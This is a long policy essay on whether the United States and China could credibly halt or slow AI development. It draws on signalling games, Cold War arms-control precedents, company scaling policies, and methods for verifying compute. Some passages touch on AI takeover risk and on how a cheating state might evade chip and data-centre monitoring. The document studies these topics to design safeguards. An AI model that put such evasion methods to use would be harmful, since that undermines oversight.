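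A penalty can also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Punishing a violation therefore didn't require a majority vote. An AI agreement could use the same rule, but it would also punish innocent countries if a rival could fake the evidence.

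These obstacles look worst if the rival is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain, so a modest increase in trust could be enough. A modest increase could also be enough for a halt. In the assurance game described earlier, at the middle level of danger, a state would halt only if it saw at least a 50% chance that its rival would too. Suppose Beijing starts at 30%, and Washington sends a signal that a sincere government would send 90% of the time and a cheating one 30% of the time. Beijing's estimate should rise to 56%, which is above the threshold.

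### A promise not to build one

Patell and Guest leave out the option of not building superintelligence at all. A promise not to build it is in several ways easier to make believable, because it concerns what a country is doing now rather than how it would behave after gaining enormous power.

A leader that breaks a halt has to train new models for months before it gains anything. If the rival notices during that time, the leader is still an ordinary great power that sanctions and lost agreements can hurt. The power shift problem returns only if the leader can hide its project until it is too late to respond. A change of president is also less dangerous, because a new government that wanted to race would start from where the halt had left it, and its rival could start again too.

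A country can also make cheating difficult by giving up the chips it would need to build advanced AI. Because it would not have built such an AI, it would not have to make one that refuses orders from its makers or control what one might invent.

Even an upfront sacrifice may show that an offer to halt is sincere, if the sincere state fears AI much more than a cheat does. In the earlier example, a state that saw a middle level of danger got −10 when both sides raced and 60 when both halted, so convincing its rival would be worth 70. A less worried state got 20 when both raced and 80 when it raced alone, so deceiving its rival would be worth only 60. If the gesture meant giving up 65, only the more worried state would make it. But if the less worried state valued winning at 200 instead of 100, deception would be worth 110 to it, so it would make the gesture too and the rival couldn't tell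 the two apart.

A halt is harder than restraint in other ways. A country that promises not to abuse its AI can still use it to cure diseases and grow richer, whereas a country that halts gives up those benefits for as long as the halt lasts. Its rival also has to be confident that it has no secret project anywhere, which is harder to verify than what a known system can do. And because a halt leaves the leader with the models it has already built, Beijing might believe that America had stopped training new ones and still worry about what Mythos could do to Chinese networks. Washington may therefore have to promise both to halt and not to abuse the AI it has.

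### Do foreign audiences believe reassurance?

Experiments offer some evidence that public promises can reassure rivals. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs, the political damage from breaking a public promise, can make an assurance credible. They also cite 2021 work by Cebul and colleagues, which found that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more believable.

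These results are encouraging but probably overstate how easily a government would believe an offer to halt. Survey respondents risk nothing by trusting the other side in an imaginary dispute, while a government that trusted a false offer could lose its security. If AI could give one country lasting dominance, the embarrassment of having lied would be small compared with that gain.

The finding about reputation fits September 2026 well, when the Chinese commentators judged Amodei's slowdown proposal partly by the restrictions he had asked for in the same essay. A long record counts for more than one speech, and Beijing sees America's record as hostile. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, describes a campaign against China's high-tech industries that began as early as Trump's first term and has intensified over the nearly ten years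 since. Its main example from that term is the decision to put Huawei on a trade blacklist.

Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and keeping diplomats in regular contact. Regular contact would help with the type shift problem, because repeated assurances would give a rival fresh evidence that the government's aims had not changed. But an insincere government could easily give the same private assurances, so they persuade little unless the government also does something that an insincere one would be reluctant to do.

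### Signals that Washington could send

A law that banned training above a set amount of compute would bind a president more than a speech would. Congress would have to repeal it in public, which would warn China. The laws that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has proposed would do less. In June he wanted testing before release, export controls on chips, and a government power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A power to block a model is weak evidence of a halt, because the government can choose not to use it.

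American presidents have also found ways around laws meant to restrain them. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, but during the 2011 air strikes on Libya the government argued that the operation did not count as "hostilities". Secrecy also weakens such laws, because the defence secretary can limit knowledge of the most sensitive military programmes to a few senior members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest removing that power for weapons that AI helps to create. A law to halt AI would need a similar rule, because otherwise it would stop the companies but leave room for a hidden government project.

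China would find it harder to send the same signal in return. The Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, so a Chinese law would not bind the leadership in the same way.

Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators from an organisation such as METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

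Evaluators would make penalties more effective by making cheating harder to hide. In the example above, a penalty of 60 does not deter cheating when the chance of detection is 50%, because a cheat expects to gain 50 and lose only 30. If evaluators raised the chance to 85%, the cheat would expect to lose 51, slightly more than the gain.

But China has no particular reason to trust an American organisation, and one company's promise is no evidence of what its competitors or the government will do. Anthropic's evaluators would also check whether the company develops AI carefully, not whether it has stopped. To verify a halt, evaluators would have to work in every large laboratory and report to someone China trusts, possibly experts from a third country. American companies would then worry that these experts might take the companies' methods abroad.

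Shutting down chips is more convincing than promising to halt, because a country cannot train a large model without chips. But a partial shutdown may not persuade a rival if the country is far ahead. With about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, American laboratories could switch off half of it and still have eight times as much. Beijing might see that as an attempt to look generous while keeping a large lead.

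How the chips are taken out of service also matters, because a company can switch a data centre back on within days. Destroying the chips is harder to reverse, but factories can make more, and the chips' owners would want compensation. Moving them abroad is less wasteful, because people could keep using existing AI systems while a foreign host controlled the power switch. The host would also have to ensure that nobody used the chips to train new systems. Of the signals considered here, moving the chips abroad probably best separates a sincere state from a cheat, since a government that planned to race would be giving up the means to do so. It would also be among the hardest for any president to accept. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would currently agree to give up such control.

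Tightening export controls on chips makes an American offer to halt less believable, because the controls protect America's lead whether or not its government is sincere, and they are most useful to a government that plans to win. The reasoning behind the controls also affects how Beijing interprets them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view in Washington that whoever first reaches something like AGI will use the advantage for strategic gain. A government that holds this view has much to gain from tricking its rival into stopping.

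Relaxing the controls could be a strong signal because it would mainly hurt a government that planned to cheat. An American government that planned to race would be equipping its main competitor. One that expected both sides to halt would lose less, since China could not use the chips to train stronger models without breaking the agreement. If relaxing the controls reduced a sincere government's payoff by 10 and a cheat's by 60, the sincere government would still come out 10 ahead in the example above, while the cheat would end up 10 behind.

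Amodei argues that tight controls on chip exports give democracies the lead they need to slow down safely. If Washington sold China the chips and a halt then collapsed, the two countries would resume the race closer together, and both might take fewer precautions. But the controls that make it safer for Washington to offer a halt can also make Beijing less likely to believe the offer.

Past changes to chip export controls, whether loosening or tightening, have not signalled much about a halt. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts how the Trump administration angered Washington's national security experts in 2025 by deciding to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. The administration was still promising to win the AI race, so Beijing had no reason to see the sales as a sign of restraint. By November 2026 Washington was tightening the rules again.

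Washington could reduce its risk by promising to loosen the chip controls step by step once both countries had halted, so that China received no extra chips before it stopped. Beijing would then have to trust an American promise about chips as well as one about AI, unless a third country held the chips from the beginning and released them on terms both governments had signed.

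## Should the state in the lead halt first?

An American government that wanted both countries to halt could begin in three ways. It could stop developing AI immediately and permanently, and hope that China followed. It could stop for a limited time, such as six months, and extend the halt only if China joined. Or it could keep developing AI during negotiations and stop on the same day as China.

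In the earlier worked example, a leader that halts first at the middle level of danger risks getting −30, the payoff for halting alone. Each state gets 60 if both halt and −10 if both race. When the two choose without seeing each other's choice, a state has to be at least 50% sure that its rival will halt before it halts itself. A public halt changes this because the follower sees what the leader has done before it decides. A follower that shares the leader's view of the danger will then halt too, since halting gives it 60 and racing alone gives it 40.

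The leader can't be certain that the follower shares its view. If r is the chance that it does, halting for good is worth 60r − 30(1 − r) to the leader. That beats the −10 from a race when r is above 22%. Now suppose the leader halts for six months and goes back to racing if nobody joins it. If the lost time lowers its payoff by 5, its worst result is −15, and the attempt is worthwhile when r is above about 7%.

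A follower that sees little danger will treat the leader's halt as a chance to overtake, and the time limit only reduces how much of its lead the leader loses before finding this out. Halting together on an agreed date would avoid this risk, but negotiations are slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took five years to get from the Glassboro meeting to the ABM Treaty. A date known in advance also gives each side a reason to speed up its work beforehand.

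### Osgood's small steps

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one state to go first, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Osgood thought that fear drove much of the arms race, because each side saw its own weapons as defensive and the other's as a threat. To reverse this, one state would announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out on schedule, and invite its rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. If the rival did so, the first state would take a larger step. If the rival took advantage, the first state would push back just enough to undo the gain, and would leave its offer open.

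Each step has to be visible, because a rival can respond only to what it can see, and its sceptics will dismiss anything it must take on trust. Each step also has to be limited enough that the state can tolerate getting nothing back. Osgood insisted that no step should weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, since that ability made it safe to take small risks. Steps should also be reversible, because otherwise the rival already has what it wanted and loses nothing by failing to respond.

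The weakness of small, reversible steps is that a government planning to cheat could take them too. Osgood addressed this by relying on a long series of steps. One small step reveals little, but a government that keeps matching larger steps while planning to cheat gives up more and more of what it hoped to gain.

### When states went first

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons but might resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. It had just finished a large series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one. The Americans went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

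President Eisenhower made a more careful offer that August. The United States would stop testing for one year from the end of October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva, and would renew the pause each year if the Soviet Union also stopped and the talks made progress. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. Eisenhower kept the American pause in place despite those two tests. None of the three powers tested again for almost three years.

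Public alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed all three governments towards a pause. The pause also disrupted little testing at first, because they had rushed through their planned tests before the deadline. By the end of 1959 the formal American commitment had lapsed, although Eisenhower promised to give notice before any new test. France, which had promised nothing, began testing in February 1960. In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later, having clearly prepared during the pause. The United States needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric testing, and President Kennedy concluded that it should "never … offer again an uninspected moratorium".

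A renewable pause held for years without a treaty, but it favoured the side that secretly prepared for it to end. A country could prepare for the end of an AI halt by stockpiling chips or training data. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, warns that companies might use a pause to generate data for later training.

Osgood's supporters most often cite Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and announced new talks in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. According to *The Kennedy Experiment*, a 1967 study by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, Premier Nikita Khrushchev responded within days by announcing that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. Later that June the two governments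 agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground.

Both sides had other reasons to agree. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Each country had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so Kennedy gave up little. The United States had already offered a similar partial ban that year, and both sides could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. The speech probably made an available agreement easier to reach. The competition continued underground, where each country went on to explode more nuclear devices than it had tested before the treaty.

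The fastest response came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and added a one-year pause in nuclear testing. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty. However, they had no system for checking the cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its share.

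However, Bush's rival was collapsing. Plotters had briefly seized power in Moscow that August, and both governments worried about losing control of warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, which left many short-range weapons without a purpose. China in 2026 has a growing AI industry and expects to catch up, so it has much less reason to answer within eight days.

### When going first failed, or nobody tried it

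President Nixon took the opposite approach to Eisenhower's in November 1969. He renounced biological weapons regardless of what other countries did, and ordered the destruction of American stocks. This may have helped persuade the Soviet Union to drop its demand, in 1971, that any treaty also cover chemical weapons. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972.

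Soviet leaders then greatly expanded their own programme. They hid much of it in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Russian government did not admit the cause until 1992.

The United States gave up little when Nixon ended its biological weapons programme, because his advisers thought such weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had just hidden the programme, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The United States had also ended its programme without first getting anything in return, so it had nothing left to withhold. Its nuclear weapons still protected it from a Soviet biological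 attack. But a leading state that permanently gave up advanced AI would have less protection if its rival secretly built a system that nobody could control.

The hydrogen bomb is the closest precedent for halting the development of a weapon before anyone has it. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to build one. Most of the committee hoped that American restraint would set an example. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test, and that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950.

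In 1952, another panel chaired by Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test and seeking an agreement that nobody would conduct one. This would have been a simultaneous halt with little need for inspectors. Truman's government rejected the idea, and the United States exploded the device on 1 November.

Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to either proposal. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting would still have been fairly safe, because the United States could have detected a Soviet test and caught up before the Soviet lead mattered.

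Sakharov and York could both be right, since Stalin might have refused and the United States might still have lost little by asking. For AI, the danger of a refusal depends on how soon the leading state would notice and how fast it could recover. A secret training run produces no fallout to detect from abroad, so the leading state might have less warning than York expected the United States to have.

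### Would slowing America slow China?

Ordinarily, a leader that stops loses ground to a rival that continues at the same speed. Kokotajlo thinks AI is different because Chinese progress draws so heavily on American progress. He did not start out thinking that America should go first. *AI 2040*, the scenario his group, the AI Futures Project, recommended in July 2026, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments reach their agreement before the United States seriously regulates AI at home.

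Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the group had paid to criticise the scenario, objected to that order. He expected AI to disrupt domestic politics in both countries well before superintelligence, and thought this might make their leaders cautious whatever happened abroad. In his view, assuming that neither country can regulate without the other would make a race seem more natural than it is. He also thought that a treaty would be more durable if it built on laws each country already had.

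Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this criticism had partly persuaded him, and that the scenario was too focused on how Washington sees the problem. Many Americans already want strict AI regulation regardless of what other countries do. He would now have the United States regulate first, watch China, and seek an agreement if China raced ahead. As a first step, he suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guessed that they now use about half for research and training, and that the change would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

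Kokotajlo expects this to slow China as well, because China draws on American progress in three ways. Chinese companies can copy what works in America, such as Anthropic's investment in coding agents. Kokotajlo also assumes that Chinese spies have penetrated all the American AI companies, though he offers no public evidence for this. The third way is distillation.

There is good evidence that distillation is widespread. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using it to extract abilities from American models. Anthropic's first report on the practice, in February 2026, described more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation" that September, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. China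 called the accusations unfounded and said the technique was common in the industry.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic research into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). These documents are better evidence than the accusations because many come from the Chinese organisations themselves. But Reuters also noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

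It is harder to establish how much slower Chinese companies would be without distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Beren, whose company Zyphra also distils models, doubts that it is essential in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Beren says that developers mostly use distilled data to get training started, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Chinese experts could also write the starting data themselves, though this would be slower and more expensive.

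Chinese laboratories also make advances of their own. Chan told a House committee that they focus on efficiency much more than American laboratories do, largely because they are short of compute. Moonshot, for example, designed Kimi K2 Thinking to store its internal numbers in a compact four-bit form, which makes it cheaper to run. American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Kimi model, among others, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

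Recent attempts to block distillation offer a partial test. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, although the report relies largely on anonymous sources. If it is right, the two companies value the outputs of American models enough to look for another source. The gap between American and Chinese models also seemed to widen that autumn, as we would expect if Kokotajlo's argument is right. But Washington was tightening its chip rules around the same time, so the safeguards may not be the cause.

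A halt would remove this help only gradually. American companies would keep selling their existing models, and Chinese companies could keep learning from them until they caught up. After that, Chinese companies would have no stronger American model to copy and no new American successes showing which methods were worth the money. An American halt would therefore slow China more after it caught up than before.

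### Does a pause hand over the lead?

If the United States paused first, it would have little time before China caught up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to close it, because it would no longer have better American models to copy. Those figures imply that Chinese companies working alone would progress at a third to two-thirds of America's present speed.

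A slowdown could preserve the lead for much longer than a halt. The table shows how long China would take to catch up from seven months behind if its own speed stayed constant.

| China's speed, compared with America's at present | If America halts | If America continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 months | 70 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 18 months |

In the top row, China makes 0.6 months of progress each month, so it closes a seven-month gap in about 12 months if America stands still. If America moves at half speed, the gap shrinks by 0.1 months each month and takes 70 months to close. The real times would probably be shorter because Chinese companies would still learn from stronger American models while they were behind. Even so, with a modest slowdown, America loses little of its lead if most Chinese progress depends on American work, but loses all of it within about a year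 and a half if Chinese laboratories can nearly match America's speed by themselves.

The AI Futures Project responds to the fear of losing the lead mainly by arguing that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The United States would ease its limits if China accelerated and keep them if China adopted similar ones, much as Osgood proposed. For illustration, the group supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while America stayed ahead. Because a 40% risk would still be appalling, the group wants domestic limits to lead to an international agreement that could gain years or decades.

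The group also argues that racing may not protect the lead. American companies cannot yet keep their models safe from the best state hackers, so China might steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If the companies improved their security during a slowdown, the United States might have a larger lead later, when it mattered more.

Restarting may be harder than this suggests. A government would have to notice that China was about to pull ahead, and Chinese laboratories might conceal their best models. Both countries would also resume the race with more chips than they had when they stopped, unless they had limited chip production too. Kokotajlo says that after a long agreement they could have ten or even a hundred times as much compute, which would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. They would add far fewer chips during a pause of a few months.

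The evidence therefore favours starting with a limited American slowdown rather than an open-ended halt. Washington could announce a six-month slowdown, publish what it had restricted, and offer tighter limits if China adopted its own. A full halt could follow once China had responded. If the danger was so close that even a slower pace was unsafe, a short halt might be worth losing the lead, but the United States would have only months to persuade China to join.

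### What companies promise when rivals race

Anthropic tried to commit itself to stopping alone. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set safeguards for each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

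Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

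Many close observers thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why any other company should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. A Chinese official could draw a similar lesson, since one of the companies most worried about AI had abandoned its promise to stop alone before a rival had even tested it. No outside body enforced the promise, and Anthropic could rewrite it. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

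The February policy replaced the old promise with conditional ones about highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument, it will delay its own model until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

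These promises may not apply when rivals are most dangerous. If Anthropic and a reckless rival are close together, Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither promise requires it to wait. A reckless Chinese developer could release Anthropic from the second promise as easily as an American one could. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies.

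OpenAI's 2018 charter made a different conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. The promise would also not halt every project, since the rival would continue with OpenAI's help.

If two governments each promise to halt once the other has halted, they can race indefinitely while keeping their word. A treaty solves this by taking effect only when all the necessary parties have ratified it. The 1963 test ban, for example, could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all ratified it. Companies could similarly sign an agreement to stop on one date, which would take effect only when every leading developer had signed. Chinese developers would have to be among them, or the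 American companies would face the problem Anthropic described.

### A staged path to a joint halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent superintelligence for now, drafted an agreement under which states would halt together. They also sketched one hypothetical path to the agreement, but do not present it as a recommendation.

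The path begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders ruling out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries would also start tracking chips and developing ways to verify compliance with a later agreement. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure communication channels and give each other notice before large training runs. Every year, they would also tell each other in confidence about their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres.

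They would not negotiate limits on training until the third stage, when they would also test their methods for checking how each side used its chips. The limits would take effect in the fourth stage, when the full agreement came into force. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. This fairly low limit would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about four times as many. The fifth stage would be for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth for building it safely.

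Like Osgood's scheme, the path starts with small steps and makes larger ones depend on them. Neither country has to stop first, so Beijing and Washington should find it easier to accept than a unilateral halt. By December 2026 they had taken a few such steps. They had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and promised to set up an incident channel, but they had not promised to warn each other of large training runs.

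The stages have no dates, and AI companies could keep building stronger models through the first three stages. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce, because AI chips may spread and AI may begin to improve itself quickly. An American slowdown could begin during the first stage and give the negotiators more time. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic limits alone could gain at most about a year. In that time, Washington and Beijing would have to complete three stages of an agreement more intrusive than the ABM Treaty, which took Washington and Moscow five years.

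## How could each side know that the other had halted?

Before halting, each government will want verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Verification helps with persuasion, because Chinese officials who doubt that American companies will stop have more reason to believe it if Chinese inspectors can enter the companies' data centres. Checks also limit the harm if the other side cheats, because a state that finds out early can restart before it has fallen far behind. In the earlier worked example, if early detection raised the payoff for halting against a racing rival from −30 to −15, a state would need to be only 20% sure that its rival would halt, instead of 50%.

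Inspectors would mostly track chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends prioritising chip tracking over searches for secret data centres, partly because several smaller sites may be able to train one model together.

### Finding the chips

New chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025). China's own chips come from a few plants that the Chinese government can open to inspectors. Both governments could order chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers and let each other's auditors watch the deliveries.

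Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had altered the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to check this for chips with a built-in security processor that reports on their use. Each bloc would keep staff and cameras in the factories, and testers would take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been altered, testing one in every thousand would give a 63% chance of picking at least one of them, rising to 99% if 5,000 had been altered, though the testers would still have to recognise the alteration.

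Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would declare them, and intelligence agencies would check the declarations against sales records, electricity use, tips from insiders and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

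The 16-chip limit is low enough to stop a large training run but not a small one. An H100 working at half its top speed does roughly 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, above which the draft bans training runs. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which a developer must get approval, in only two weeks.

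The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 950 megawatts, and the record capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Satellites can photograph such sites without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* identifies sites where the images did not match what companies had announced. However, satellite images reveal little about what the chips inside are computing.

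A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that chip designers add software for such checks to catch smugglers. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies, because a thief who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

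### Telling training from ordinary use

The AI systems that stay in use during a halt run on the same chips companies use for training, so inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

One method is to account for every hour of chip time. A data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors check it, and the operator shows that too few hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The register has to be very precise. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the register covered 99% of them, the remaining 720,000 would be enough for about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, slightly more than the draft agreement allows. A run of that size would break the agreement, but it would be smaller than the one behind DeepSeek's R1 and would not produce a frontier model.

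Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips must keep exchanging updates to the model, whereas chips used to answer questions mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. At ten megabytes a second, sending an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours. Developers can send updates less often and compress them more, but there is little evidence on how well this works at the largest scale. The limit would certainly slow training, but nobody knows by how much.

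Inspectors could also rerun some of the chips' computations. Devices called network taps would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, and the operator would declare which program the chips had run. Inspectors would pick a random sample of records, run the declared program again and compare its output with the recorded output. An operator who had used the chips for something else could not know in advance which records they would pick. If 1% of the records were false and inspectors checked 500, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false record.

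These methods cannot stop people from finding ways to build better AI with the same chips. The draft agreement would therefore ban some research on AI methods and research that would make cheating easier. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think these measures are likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedents. The measures would probably work less well against a secret government project than against a company, since an engineer who told foreigners about a government project could go to prison in either country. But a project that needed hundreds of skilled people would have to keep all of them quiet, and rivals might notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing.

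### What exists and what is still missing

Inspectors can already count chips, install cameras, study satellite pictures and interview staff. A chip can also prove to an outsider that it is a genuine Nvidia product, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Inspectors mainly lack tools to check a computation without exposing it.

Network taps seem affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Taps on the much faster connections inside would add 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of recording it all. An operator might still smuggle out results, for instance by varying the timing of messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an April 2026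 paper, describes a gateway device designed to block such tricks. A demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody had built one when the paper came out.

Researchers are now trying to combine the parts. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they had mostly agreed on a first workable product, which would fit into existing data centres. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still calling for test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre.

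Estimates of how long it would take to prepare for verification vary. Plan A, the agreement described in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies on equipment that would take one or two years to prepare, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the plan's text. Researchers at Oxford thought in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify rules for large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart had judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research first.

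Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. China could catch up within a year if America stopped alone, and the equipment for Plan A might take longer than that to build. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours.

Governments that could not wait for the missing technology would have to let inspectors see more. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace it. The United States and China could, for example, disconnect their largest training clusters in front of each other's inspectors and post guards at the clusters. This would be crude and take many chips away from people using existing AI, but it could begin as soon as both governments agreed.

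### How much could stay hidden?

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres that their owners could declare. Alexander estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A assumes that a cheating government has hidden the rest and uses all of it in one secret project.

Such a project would be slow because it would have few chips. In the plan's scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of it goes to AI research. The secret project has about 500,000. The open projects therefore have 200 times as much compute for research, so a month of their work would take the secret project almost 17 years if both used the same methods. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to set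 off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Some people think a small project could reach superintelligence much sooner. Kokotajlo replies that if a hidden project could do it in two years, the companies' giant data centres could do it in a few months. Anyone who thinks AI is that hard to control should be even more afraid of the present race. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement, but it does not show that a hidden project would take longer.

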